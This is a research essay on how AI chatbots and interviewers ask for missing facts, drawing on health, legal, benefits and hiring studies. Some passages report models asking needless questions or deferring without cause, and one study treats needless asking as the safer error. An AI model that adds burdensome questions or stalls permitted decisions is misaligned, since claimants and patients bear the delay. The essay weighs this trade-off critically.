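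Some people will need more than a choice of format. Among 11,391 adults who used American services for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, 62% answered the survey questions and, in the interviewers' judgment, understood them and responded consistently, according to an abstract on Behaviorist Book Club. Most answered either nearly all the questions or almost none. If someone answers almost none, the decision-maker needs to find the facts another way, perhaps by watching how the person manages or by asking someone who knows them well.

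Suppose a benefits office asks a man with an intellectual disability whether he can cook, then whether he needs help with cooking, and he says yes to both. He could be acquiescing, but both answers could also be true. An interviewer could ask him to describe the last time he made dinner. If he cannot begin, she could show him photos of his own kitchen and ask who turned on the cooker. He might point to the cooker and name his support worker, then point to the toaster and say "me". The office should record those answers, along with the questions and photos that helped him, instead of ticking a box to say that he can cook.

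## Health advice from chatbots and the facts patients leave out

People who ask a chatbot about their health usually choose what to tell it. They then decide, partly based on its reply, whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. This decision is consequential even though no institution makes it, and a missing fact can do as much harm as it can in a benefits application.

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of chatbot health advice at the University of Oxford. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is always exhausted and out of breath. The researchers had 1,298 people in the UK play the patient, name a condition that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do next. They assigned each person to use one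 of three AI models or to a control group that used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. All three date from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them. The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios with no participant in between. The table combines each model's results from The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* with the participants' results from Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*.

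| Who judged the case | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group, which did not use the chatbots, named a relevant condition 47% of the time, more often than the people who used them. The control group did no worse at choosing what to do.

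Better conversations could not have prevented every error, because the models recommended the wrong action in more than four cases out of ten even when given every fact in the scenario. Llama 3 almost always named a relevant condition but recommended the wrong action slightly more than half the time. However, the models named a relevant condition in an average of 94.9% of cases on their own, and people using them did so in under 34.5%. That drop must have come from the interaction between the person and the model.

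### Facts people did not know to mention

The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants had often given the model incomplete or incorrect information. One participant, whose scenario was about gallstones, did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, and the model missed the diagnosis. Gallstones typically hurt in the upper right of the abdomen, which helps distinguish them from an ordinary stomach upset. Someone who doesn't know this has no reason to think the location matters more than other details, such as what she ate, but she could easily say where it hurts if the model asked.

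Participants worked from a written scenario, so poor memory probably explains little of what they left out. Real patients also have to notice and remember their symptoms, but they know how the pain feels and can answer questions that the scenario does not cover.

A person can also mention every symptom and still get the wrong advice because of how they describe one. The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* describes two participants given the same scenario, a life-threatening bleed on the brain. Both reported a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The chatbot correctly told the one who wrote of the "worst headache ever" to go to hospital, but it advised the one who called the headache "terrible" to lie down in a dark room.

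The two phrases mean much the same to most people, but doctors listen for a sudden headache that is worse than any before it. The chatbot would have got the same information from both participants if it had asked how quickly the pain came on and whether it was the worst they had ever had. It was still at fault, because the stiff neck and sensitivity to light should have been enough for it to send both to hospital.

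Facts also come out late when people ask about their own health. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) draws on about 11,000 English-language health conversations from two large collections of chatbot logs. In one of them, a person asked how to lower a particular laboratory result and only later mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and said that nothing could be done. Paruchuri and colleagues give examples like this but do not count how often facts come out late.

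In about 23% of messages asking about treatment, people asked a leading question, such as whether a particular treatment would work, instead of asking which treatment would be best. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of these messages. One judged 26 of the treatments inappropriate and the other judged 28, but they agreed on only 18. Some people asked how much of a herb or supplement to take when it was not an accepted treatment. If a chatbot only supplies a dose, the person may never mention what they are trying to treat or what else they are taking.

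When someone omits a fact, the remedy is to ask about that particular fact. A general question like "Is there anything else I should know?" is less useful, because the person would have to know what is relevant to answer it. Conrad and Schober's respondents had the same difficulty when interviewers invited them to ask about anything unclear.

### Getting a chatbot to ask first

Researchers at Google tried to build a chatbot that would ask such questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies in which a total of 163 people asked about their own health.

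In the first study, ten people with unexplained symptoms tried two prototypes. One answered immediately and then asked for more information, while the other asked at least four questions before it answered. Eight of the ten preferred to wait for the answer. One woman said that "trying to figure out the level of information that I need to give" was sometimes one of her main issues.

The second study went less well. The chatbot gave longer answers and did not always put its questions in the same place, and only one person in ten answered any of them directly. Some had not noticed the questions, and another thought they were "rhetorical questions to consider". Asking these people more questions would not have helped, because they did not realize the chatbot needed answers.

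In the third study, the researchers tried putting the chatbot's answer in a separate column, leaving only its questions in the main conversation. Six people preferred this layout and four preferred a single column. The researchers kept the two columns in the final version, which they called the Wayfinding AI. It gave a provisional answer immediately and updated it as the person added context.

The fourth study compared the Wayfinding AI with the ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the Google model the team had developed it from. Each of 130 people used both for at least three minutes, in random order and without knowing which was which. Most later shared their conversations with the researchers.

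The Wayfinding AI asked a specific question in its first reply in 88% of the shared conversations, compared with 8% for the ordinary chatbot. People responded with details, such as "I have painful itching" when it asked about a rash. People using the ordinary chatbot more often asked it to expand on its answer or moved to another subject. Conversations about the cause of symptoms averaged 5.0 turns with the Wayfinding AI and 3.3 with the ordinary chatbot. On other health topics, such as diet, the difference in length could have been due to chance.

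When people rated each chatbot separately, they were more satisfied with the Wayfinding AI's helpfulness, questions, and efficiency, and with how well it understood their goals and tailored its answers to their situation. When they compared the two directly, they still preferred it on most of these points, but not on efficiency, and they had no clear preference about which one they would use next time.

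The two chatbots differed in layout as well as in how they asked questions, so the study cannot show how much each change contributed. The researchers also did not check whether people received correct advice or became healthier, and they left health outcomes to future work.

### Whether the questions improved the answers

A much larger Google study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), did measure accuracy. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a symptom chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four interviewed the user. The researchers compared the chatbot's list of five possible diagnoses with the diagnosis that some participants said a clinician had given them. The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average than the user-led version.

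Two of the interviewing versions followed the standard questions doctors learn to ask, such as when the symptom began, where it is and what makes it worse. The other two chose their own questions. The standard questions led to a correct diagnosis in about 78% of cases and the chatbot's own questions in 72%, a difference that could be due to chance. For common symptoms, a fairly fixed list may gather the facts about as well as a free conversation, and an organisation can check the list in advance.

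Fewer than one in ten participants reported a clinician's diagnosis, and those who did may have misremembered it. But the comparison between versions is still useful because participants were randomly assigned to them. Clinicians who read the same conversations proposed the correct diagnosis less often than the AI did, though they might have done better if they had asked the questions themselves.

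Patient ratings are a poor substitute for this sort of check. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a structured Google chatbot that gathered context and then helped people plan what to ask their doctor. A control group got the same underlying model with minimal instructions. The study included 802 adults. Of those who rated the structured chatbot, 74% felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57% in the control group. Clinicians who didn't know the study's design also judged the structured conversations more comprehensive (67% against 51%).

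Yet Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between patients' and clinicians' ratings of the conversations. This weakens the case for the Wayfinding AI, because that case rests on users' opinions. Tan and colleagues also asked people two weeks later how their visit had gone, but only 59 of those who replied had seen a clinician, and the differences between the groups were not significant.

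### When a harmless message hides a dangerous fact

More recent models still often give advice before they ask anything. For *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) sent four short opening messages to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026. One read "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". In nine of the 12 first replies, the model suggested things to do at home before the patient had answered any questions. The other three replies, all to "chest hurt", gave warnings and asked questions.

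The vomiting patient was a diabetic who had skipped an insulin injection, which can be fatal. None of the models' first replies asked about long-term illness or regular medicines. The researchers then added an instruction to ask the most important questions before giving advice. With this instruction, all 12 first replies asked questions before giving advice, but only one of the three replies to the vomiting message asked about major medical conditions.

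In another version of the test, a simulated patient revealed medical facts only in reply to the model's questions. The diabetes came out in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it. The script then had the patient disclose the skipped insulin, and every model recognised the danger. The models had the medical knowledge but had not asked for the fact they needed to apply it. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which tested newer models including GPT-6 Sol on simulated users, also found that a model can do what the user asks and still miss important medical history.

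Hua and colleagues ran each case only once per model in each condition, so their counts do not show how often this happens. But the results do suggest that an AI that fails to ask needs both an instruction to ask questions before advising and a short list of facts it must establish first for each complaint. For vomiting, that list should include long-term illnesses and regular medicines.

The order of questions and advice matters because many people send only one message. Paruchuri and colleagues found that 55% of the conversations they collected ended after a single message and reply. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) analysed patients' conversations with a chatbot from 956 medical visits and found that 81.5% ended that way. Some of these people only wanted a definition and needed no follow-up. But a diabetic who reads three paragraphs about crackers and sips of water may well close the chat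 before she reaches a final question about her medical history.

People may also lose patience if a chatbot asks more questions before giving advice. In Tan and colleagues' study, about 42% of conversations ended early, at similar rates for the structured chatbot and the ordinary one. A chatbot should therefore ask only about facts that could change its advice, starting with the most urgent.

### Correct answers that people did not use

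Some participants in the Oxford trial received useful advice and did not follow it. eNCA's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* reports that people sometimes misunderstood or ignored the chatbot's advice. According to The Decoder, the models suggested 2.2 possible conditions on average, and participants adopted about 1.33 of them. Only around a third of the conditions they adopted were correct.

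Suppose the chatbot asks the new mother good questions and she gives it all the facts. It tells her that she may be short of sleep, be anaemic or have a blood clot in her lungs, and that a clot needs urgent treatment. Her baby wakes every two hours, so she settles on lack of sleep and goes to bed. She went wrong by treating the list as an invitation to pick the most likely explanation, when a clot is dangerous enough to need ruling out first.

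More questions about her symptoms would not prevent this. The chatbot should probably begin with what to do and how soon, explain which possibility makes it urgent, and leave the rest until later. It could then ask "What are you going to do now?" rather than "Does that make sense?" If she says she will try to get some sleep, it can correct her. The Oxford trial did not test any of these changes.

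A written summary may help too. Hua and colleagues' instruction also told the models to give patients a short account of their symptoms to read to a clinician. The models did this in 10 of 12 conversations with the instruction and in none without it. The researchers did not assess how useful the summaries were, but a nurse who hears "skipped my insulin" does not have to rely on the patient's own idea of what is wrong.

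The AI can also misinterpret what the patient writes. In another of Hua and colleagues' cases, a 60-year-old man with stomach pain wrote that he was going to "drink and sleep", meaning drink alcohol. Without the extra instruction, OpenAI's model interpreted this as water and told him that small sips were a good idea. It could have asked what he was planning to drink.

### Knowing the procedure but not the patient's progress

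A system can have all the medical guidance it needs and still lack a fact that the patient can see. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (Bali, Arakawa and colleagues, 2026) studied 73 skin cancer patients with an average age of 72. While they waited for their surgery to be completed, the patients practised a 14-step procedure for dressing a mock wound. They could ask questions of a voice assistant, which a researcher operated behind the scenes.

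They asked 171 questions, of which 160 needed a reply. For 67 of those (42%), the answer depended on something the instructions could not supply, such as what the patient was holding or had already done. One patient asked, "Is this the tape?"

The researchers then put the same questions to seven AI models. When the models had only the conversation so far, an average of 68% of their replies contained an error. This fell to 63% when they also had all 14 steps, and to 55% when they had a four-page aftercare guide as well. GPT-4o did most of the marking, and its judgments agreed fairly well with those of two people who checked a tenth of the replies.

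But six of the seven models moved on too soon more often when they had the full procedure. One patient who was washing their hands asked, "Do I do it?" With only the conversation to go on, the model replied about hand washing. When it also had the full procedure, it introduced the next step, although nothing showed that the patient had finished. The procedure listed the steps but didn't show which one the patient had reached. After the researchers added it, 35 replies began to move on too soon, and only seven stopped doing so.

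The models also confirmed things they could not see. When a patient asked, "This is Vaseline, right?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said it was, though it had no camera. In a later test, the researchers told some newer models not to guess what they could not see and not to move on early. Their error rate still averaged 47.5%, and the lowest was 28%.

Bali and colleagues also wrote model replies with a medical professional, using only the information the AI models had. When these replies could not answer a question directly, they often described what the patient should look for. From this, the researchers developed four ways to respond, depending on who can establish the missing fact.

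| Response | When it fits | Reply to "Is this the tape?" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The assistant knows what the patient is holding | "Yes, that's the tape." |
| Describe | The patient can compare the object with a description | "The tape is white and cloth-like, about an inch wide." |
| Ask | The patient can supply the missing fact | "What does the label say?" |
| Admit not knowing | Neither of them can tell | "I can't confirm that one. Bring it to your next visit." |

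An AI that advises benefit claimants could choose among the same four responses. If a woman asks whether her sister counts as part of her household, the AI may know the whole rule but not where the sister lives during term. It should ask before it answers. If the woman isn't sure how many nights her sister spends at home, explaining the rule in more detail won't settle it, and the AI should say what is still unknown and pass the question to someone who can find out.

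## Whether AI models ask, decide or refer a case to a person

An AI system handling a claim can decide it on the facts it has, ask the claimant for another fact, or refer the case to a person. Referral is the usual form of deferral, which means declining to decide and either passing the case on or holding it until more is known. If the missing fact is how many nights the claimant's sister spends at home, it makes sense to ask the claimant, who can usually say. If two officials read the household rule differently, her answer won't settle the disagreement, and the case should go to someone with the authority to interpret the rule.

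### What a question is worth

A system should ask a question if the answer would reduce the expected loss from its decision by more than the burden of asking. The expected loss is the chance that the decision is wrong multiplied by the harm it would do if wrong. Decision theorists call this reduction the value of information.

Suppose a benefits office's records make it 80% likely that a claimant is no longer eligible. Wrongly stopping her payments would do 10 units of harm, and wrongly continuing them would do 4. The expected loss is 2 (20% of 10) if the office stops the payments and 3.2 (80% of 4) if it continues them. If the office decides without asking her anything, it should therefore stop the payments.

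Suppose one question would show whether she is eligible, and everyone understands it perfectly. The office would then make no mistakes, so the question is worth 2. The office should ask it if the total burden of asking, including her time and trouble as well as its own, is less than 2.

But people misunderstand questions. Suppose 30% of eligible claimants and 30% of ineligible ones give the answer expected from the other group. Of 100 claimants like her, 20 are eligible and 80 are not, so 14 eligible people and 24 ineligible ones give an answer suggesting eligibility. Most of these 38 are ineligible, but the office should still keep paying them all, because stopping would do 140 units of harm and continuing does 96. It stops paying the other 62, six of whom are eligible, which does another 60 units of harm. The total is 156, or 1.56 per claimant, so the question is now worth only 0.44.

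If 40% of eligible claimants and 40% of ineligible claimants give the misleading answer, 12 eligible and 32 ineligible people will seem eligible. Continuing to pay them would do 128 units of harm, and stopping would do 120. The office should therefore stop the payments whatever the claimant says, so asking the question has no value.

The value of the question in the example reaches zero when about 38% of answers are misleading. Explaining the question can therefore be worth more than adding another one. In Conrad and Schober's hard situations, 13% of answers were wrong when interviewers could explain freely. At that error rate, the question would be worth about 1.3.

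The result also depends on how much harm the office thinks each mistake does. If it assigned 4 units of harm both to wrongly stopping a payment and to wrongly continuing one, even the question with 30% misleading answers would be worthless. An office that is less concerned about cutting off eligible people therefore has less reason to ask them questions.

Referral fits into the same calculation. Suppose a caseworker always finds the right answer, but the time and delay count as a loss of 1.5 per case. Referring everyone then gives an average loss of 1.5, slightly less than asking the 30% question and acting on the answers. Asking everyone, referring the 38 whose answers suggest they are eligible, and stopping payments to the rest reduces the average to 1.17, plus the loss from asking. But the six eligible people who gave a misleading answer still lose their payments without a caseworker looking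 at their files, so they need a way to appeal.

### What models do when facts are missing

Like patients, people who ask for legal advice leave out facts that matter. In a pilot study for *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 undergraduates, half of them law students, had two minutes to read about a real Chinese civil case. They then wrote to a legal adviser from memory, as if they were the plaintiff. Across 50 cases, the students without legal training included 68.1% of the key facts and the law students included 86.6%, in messages of similar length. A real litigant would remember her own case better than these students did, but she might be no better at telling which facts matter.

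The researchers sent the incomplete messages to three AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Depending on the model, 34% to 41% of the replies simply predicted the verdict, and 4% to 7% said the information was inadequate. The rest gave general advice, some of which covered how the outcome would depend on the missing fact.

Telling a model to ask when something important is missing changes this, but it can also produce needless questions. In the main test, ten models with that instruction read two versions of each of 432 consultations based on real judgments, one with all the key facts and one without. Claude Opus 5 had the best overall score. It treated 84% of the incomplete consultations as incomplete, but also 39% of the complete ones. Across the ten models, the rate of needless asking ranged from 38% to 52%. Zhang and colleagues regard needless asking as the safer error, since a premature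 verdict can mislead someone badly. That view is reasonable for a person seeking advice, who can ignore the question, but less so for a claimant whose payment depends on answering it.

None of those models could refer the case to anyone. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let three models make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact, or defer to a clinician. They took 50 invented patients from a public dataset and revealed a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the evidence about each, making 200 situations. The models didn't know how much was hidden.

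| Model | Decided | Asked | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |

At least two of the models chose differently in 137 of the 200 situations. Qwen asked for more information in half the cases where it already had all the information it needed. If a health service switched from Gemini to GPT, its clinicians could receive many more referrals, even though its patients had not changed.

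The table cannot show which model chose best, because the dataset contains the correct diagnoses but not when a model should have asked or deferred. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, since Yang and Wu turned off GPT's reasoning but left the other models on their default settings.

With only two options, deciding or abstaining, Qwen made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones, and left 63 cases undecided. When it could also ask for information, it made 78 correct and 30 wrong, and left 92 undecided, including 25 in which it had asked for information that did not exist. If every undecided case went to a clinician, the third option would have meant 29 more referrals and two fewer wrong diagnoses. That is worthwhile only if a wrong diagnosis is at least about 15 times as bad as a referral, and a difference of two could easily be chance.

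### When asking makes the decision worse

AI models do not always ignore unhelpful answers, so asking a question can make their decisions worse. In theory, the only drawback of a question is the burden of asking it, because the decision-maker can ignore an unhelpful answer.

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned medical exam questions into conversations. The model being tested started with only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, while a second AI had the full record and played the patient. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 3. The models never asked anything unless their instructions gave them the option. When they could choose at each turn between asking and answering, their accuracy was on average 11.3% lower than when they answered immediately from the initial facts. GPT-4 was an exception, as was the larger Llama 3 on one of the two sets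 of cases.

GPT-3.5 got 45.6% of the general medical questions right when it answered immediately and 42.2% when it could ask for more information first. It often repeated questions or asked about things that were not in the record. When the researchers deleted the repeats and rewrote the conversation as a plain paragraph, its accuracy rose to about 48%. So the answers contained useful information, but the model had trouble using it as a dialogue.

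Li and colleagues improved results by having the model explain and rate its confidence on a five-point scale before each choice, and by averaging three attempts. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to 50.2%, still below the 55.8% it scored with the full record. All these models are obsolete, and current ones may not show the same drop in accuracy.

But irrelevant questions still did harm in the 2026 legal test. Zhang and colleagues had models predict whether the court would support, partly support or dismiss each claim. They scored the predictions on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the court and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table gives the scores for three of the models.

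| Information the model had | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete account only | 0.431 | 0.428 | 0.357 |
| Plus answers to irrelevant questions | 0.386 | 0.373 | 0.303 |
| Plus answers to the model's own questions | 0.518 | 0.479 | 0.428 |
| Plus answers that supplied the missing facts | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.488 |
| Complete account | 0.646 | 0.623 | 0.592 |

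For the rows on irrelevant questions and on missing facts, the researchers showed the model the key facts and told it to write questions that either avoided or asked for them. The same model then predicted the verdict with access only to the conversation. All three models did worse after three irrelevant exchanges than with no exchange at all. Perhaps the extra detail drew attention to a side issue, or made the account look more complete than it was.

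The models' own questions helped all three, and eight of the ten models in the full test. This is the strongest evidence here for letting a model ask questions. But a benefits office that adds follow-up questions should check whether its decisions improve, because longer files can also make decisions worse.

In 105 situations, Yang and Wu compared the effect of a question Qwen chose from a list with that of a question picked at random. Qwen made a diagnosis 68% of the time after its own question and 57% of the time after the random one. Those diagnoses were right 65% and 67% of the time, respectively. Choosing the question seems to have made Qwen more likely to make a diagnosis without making its diagnoses more reliable, although the sample is too small to be sure.

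### Choosing the question

Even when the instructions required a question, Claude Opus 5 did not ask a relevant and answerable one in either of two attempts in 26% of the incomplete legal consultations. The three models in the table were weakest when the missing fact concerned an amount of money. This matters for benefits decisions, which often depend on how much somebody earned and when.

A model can answer correctly without asking good questions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues report in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) that a mid-sized model could answer 60% to 70% of the MediQ cases correctly from the opening facts alone. They therefore built 5,251 problems for which they could establish exactly which facts were needed. The problems use logic puzzles, arithmetic, gene networks, clinical guidelines and the game Twenty Questions.

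Models usually noticed that information was missing but underestimated how much. On the logic puzzles, they seldom identified the exact set of missing facts when there were two or more, even if the researchers told them how many were missing. They did better when they asked, read the answer and asked again than when they asked everything at once, even with the same number of questions. A poor first question did little damage if the second was good.

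In the clinical problems, models that collected all the right facts in the wrong order gave fewer correct answers. If a patient has arm pain, for example, the model needs to ask where it is worst before choosing the next question. It should ask about redness if the pain is in the forearm, and whether the fingers change colour in the cold if it is in the hand. A benefits interview has similar branches, since the interviewer should find out whether someone resigned before asking why.

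*InfoGatherer* (2026) describes a more systematic way to choose questions. The system searches medical textbooks or legal documents and builds a network that links each possible conclusion to the facts that would support it. For a patient with a cough and a sore throat, the possible conclusions might be an allergy, flu and COVID. The system can assign some weight to "flu or COVID" without dividing it between the two. This distinguishes not knowing which of them the patient has from having evidence that they are equally likely.

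The system works out how every possible reply to each unasked question would change its beliefs, weights the replies by likelihood, and picks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most. It begins by breaking up broad groups such as "flu or COVID", where it might ask about loss of smell, then separates the remaining candidates. It answers when one possibility reaches 85%, and abstains if none has after 15 turns.

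With GPT-5 nano, a small model, this method answered 66.5% of 211 legal questions correctly after an average of 5.9 turns, compared with 27.2% after 9.4 turns for the method from MediQ. On 1,273 medical questions, it answered 69.3% correctly, compared with 59.1% for MediQ's method, and again took fewer turns. A version of this method with ordinary probabilities did only slightly worse in both subjects, so most of the advantage over MediQ's method came from other parts of the system, such as the documents and the network.

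However, a question can reduce uncertainty without avoiding any loss. In the benefits example where 40% of answers are misleading, an answer would move the probability that the claimant is ineligible from 80% to either 73% or 86%. That question has some value by the standard *InfoGatherer* uses, but the office would stop the payments either way. A fixed threshold of 85% also treats every mistake as equally serious. For a consequential decision, designers could keep the network but rank the questions by how much harm their answers would prevent.

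### Disagreement about when a model should have asked

Developers often use one AI model to judge another's answers, so it matters whether AI judges recognise when a fact is missing. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each replied to the shortened conversations. A reply was good if it acknowledged that information was missing, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question, and bad if it answered confidently as if nothing were missing.

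All four models then judged all the replies. GPT-5.5 judged 14% of its own replies overconfident, which made it the second safest model. The other three judges put its figure at 30%, close to the worst. Claude was safest either way. GPT-5.5 judged 6% of Claude's replies overconfident, and the judges other than Claude put the figure at 8%.

Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician, rated 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them. The clinicians found 52% and 70% of the replies appropriate, while the AI judges' figures ranged from 66% to 84%. The stricter clinician rejected about one in four of the replies that all four AI judges approved.

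The study has clear weaknesses. Many of the shortened messages stopped in the middle of a word, which real patients' messages rarely do, and when Afrasyab checked 33 of them, 14 were still answerable. Afrasyab was the sole author and founded the company that paid for the work. But the AI judges were also more lenient than the stricter of the two independent clinicians, so the finding that they were lenient does not depend on Afrasyab's own ratings.

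The clinicians agreed with each other on only 74% of the replies. Afrasyab suggests they may have been applying two defensible policies: asking before giving any advice, and giving cautious advice immediately while saying what is uncertain. If so, more accurate judging cannot settle the disagreement, and whoever runs the system has to choose a policy.

AI companies' general guidance leaves much of this choice to the model. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave (OpenAI, 2025), told them to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Its example of a misunderstanding is a model that deletes all the user's files when asked to clean up the desktop. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026, so that wording may have changed. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*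 (2026) generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, to help the model handle situations that rules might not anticipate.

A general assistant should probably use judgment about whether to ask, decide or refer, because its tasks vary so much, from arranging a holiday to editing a letter. A benefits office makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, so it can estimate how much harm each mistake does and write rules for when the system must ask or refer. If a claimant says that nobody asked her, a tribunal can then check whether the system followed those rules.

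### The case against asking more

Answering a question takes time and effort, and more of both for someone who is ill, reads poorly or is answering in a second language. AI makes follow-up questions almost free for the agency, so the system's designers need to deliberately consider the burden on claimants.

Asking questions or referring a case also delays the decision. While the office waits for a reply, the claimant bears the risk if her payments have been suspended; otherwise the office does. Yang and Wu warn that questions can prolong a case without improving the decision, and that needless deferral can hold up care or overload clinicians. Referral is useful only if the caseworker, recruiter or other person who receives the case has time to look at it.

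Some people will give up when asked a question. In the NORC experiment, asking for more detail roughly doubled the share who dropped out. The harm depends on what would have happened without the question. In the worked example, the office was going to stop the payments anyway, so a claimant who gives up is no worse off. But suppose the office asks 100 claimants who almost certainly qualify to explain a small mismatch. If six give up and lose their payments, asking has caused 60 units of harm. The office could avoid most of this by continuing to pay people who do not reply, as long as the rest of the evidence is in their favour.

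Questions can also be intrusive. Asking a woman whether her partner has hurt her may be justified if the answer would get her a safe home sooner. If she already qualifies on other grounds, the question can only upset her and add a sensitive fact to her file. Under the rule about expected loss, the AI would not ask, because her answer could not change the decision.

### Simulated people who understand every question

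The tests that let models ask questions used invented patients and clients, who are much easier to question than real ones. In Yang and Wu's test, the answers came straight from the patient's record. In MediQ, the AI playing the patient chose relevant facts from a list. Legal experts found that the simulated clients in Zhang and colleagues' test gave correct and sufficient answers to 94% of direct questions and 92% of questions in everyday language. By contrast, people in Conrad and Schober's hard situations were usually wrong when nobody could explain the question.

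Zhang and colleagues also tested less cooperative clients. Some gave a vague first answer and the full facts only if the model asked again, which lowered Claude Opus 5's score from 0.518 to 0.478. Others gave a wrong or incomplete answer and corrected it unprompted in their next message, which lowered the score to 0.450. The other two models tested also did worse with both kinds of client.

Even these clients were easier than the babysitter who says she has several jobs, because she doesn't know she has made a mistake and would not correct it in her next message. A model that asked her how many jobs she has could get full marks for asking about the right fact at the right time, but the file would still be wrong. The Oxford trial of health chatbots showed that results without real users can be far too optimistic.

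Simulations are still useful for testing whether a model detects that a fact is missing, and they cost far less than trials with people. Researchers could make them harder by having the simulated client misunderstand a word such as "job" or "household", then checking whether the model detects the misunderstanding. They would have to question real claimants to learn how common such misunderstandings are.

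## Job interviews conducted by an AI

Unlike simulated clients, job applicants have something to gain from their answers. Tens of thousands of them have taken part in a randomised trial of an AI interviewer, and *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports the latest results. According to *The Rise of the AI Interviewers* (Maurer, 2026), AI interviewers are now spreading quickly, partly because applicants who use AI are sending recruiters too many applications to handle.

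The trial ran in the Philippines from March to June 2025. A recruitment company, PSG Global Solutions, was hiring customer service staff for American and European clients. It randomly assigned 40,103 applications to a phone interview with an AI, 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a choice between the two. Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes the procedure in detail.

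Recruiters and the AI used the same interview guide, which covered up to 14 topics. They asked where applicants lived, whether they could commute and work changing shifts, what they wanted from their careers, and what work they had done. The AI said at the start that it was an AI and that a human would make the decision. Applicants also took a test of English and analytical skills. A recruiter then reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to offer the applicant a job.

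### More offers, and more people who turned up

Applicants assigned to the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and had 18% better retention, according to *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, an unsigned note on a January 2026 version of the paper. The table gives the underlying numbers from the 2025 version, where retention increased by 17%.

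| Of every 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed after a month | 46 | 54 |

Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that people who started after an AI interview were 6% more likely to stay, but that figure covers everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started. Of those who accepted, 73% started in the AI group and 69% in the human group. Of those who started, about 82% in each group lasted the month, so the difference in retention arose before the first day. Many people who accept these jobs skip the training or fail the client's checks. An interviewer who consistently asks about commuting and night shifts may identify more of them in advance, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

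When Jabarian and Henkel asked the company's recruiters to predict the results, 61% expected the AI's interviews to be of lower quality, and only 13% expected better retention.

People in the AI group who accepted offers were more likely to start the job, and the 2026 version reports no decline in productivity. This suggests that recruiters had not just lowered their standards for people the AI had interviewed, because the extra hires would then probably have done worse. The experiment cannot show how many rejected applicants would have done the job well.

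### The same guide, with different follow-ups

Jabarian and Henkel call their explanation "controlled variance". The AI followed the interview guide more closely than the recruiters did but still responded to what each applicant said. Jabarian and Henkel think this gave recruiters more of the information they needed.

Suppose an applicant says she left her last call centre job after two months. Recruiters assess how likely people are to quit, so this counts against her. If the interviewer asks why she left, she can explain that the office moved and her commute grew to three hours. An interviewer who is only allowed to read out fixed questions would miss this, as would one who forgets to ask about that job.

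The AI covered a median of nine topics per interview, and the recruiters covered five. The averages were closer, at 6.8 and 5.5, probably because many of the AI's interviews ended early. *When Consistency Beats Intelligence* reports that in the January 2026 version, the AI covered 45% of the guide's topics and the recruiters 38%. So the AI was more consistent, but it did not cover the same topics every time.

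Some of the difference came from recruiters ending interviews sooner. They stopped about a quarter of their interviews because the applicant did not meet some requirement, such as living close enough, whereas the AI stopped 7%. Stopping early saves time if the applicant is unsuitable, but someone who lives too far away may be about to move.

Fuller, Sesser and Leeds (2026), in *Job Interviews Aren't Focusing on AI Skills. They Should*, analysed 23,000 interview transcripts and found that interviewers frequently returned to the same topics instead of covering new ones.

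But the extra offers may have other causes. Recruiters judged the interviews they had conducted themselves, while the AI's interviews went to a recruiter who had not interviewed the applicant. No group had one person interview and another decide, so separating the two jobs could explain some of the effect. Recruiters also gave interview scores less weight, and the English test more, when the AI had done the interviewing, which is odd if its interviews contained better information.

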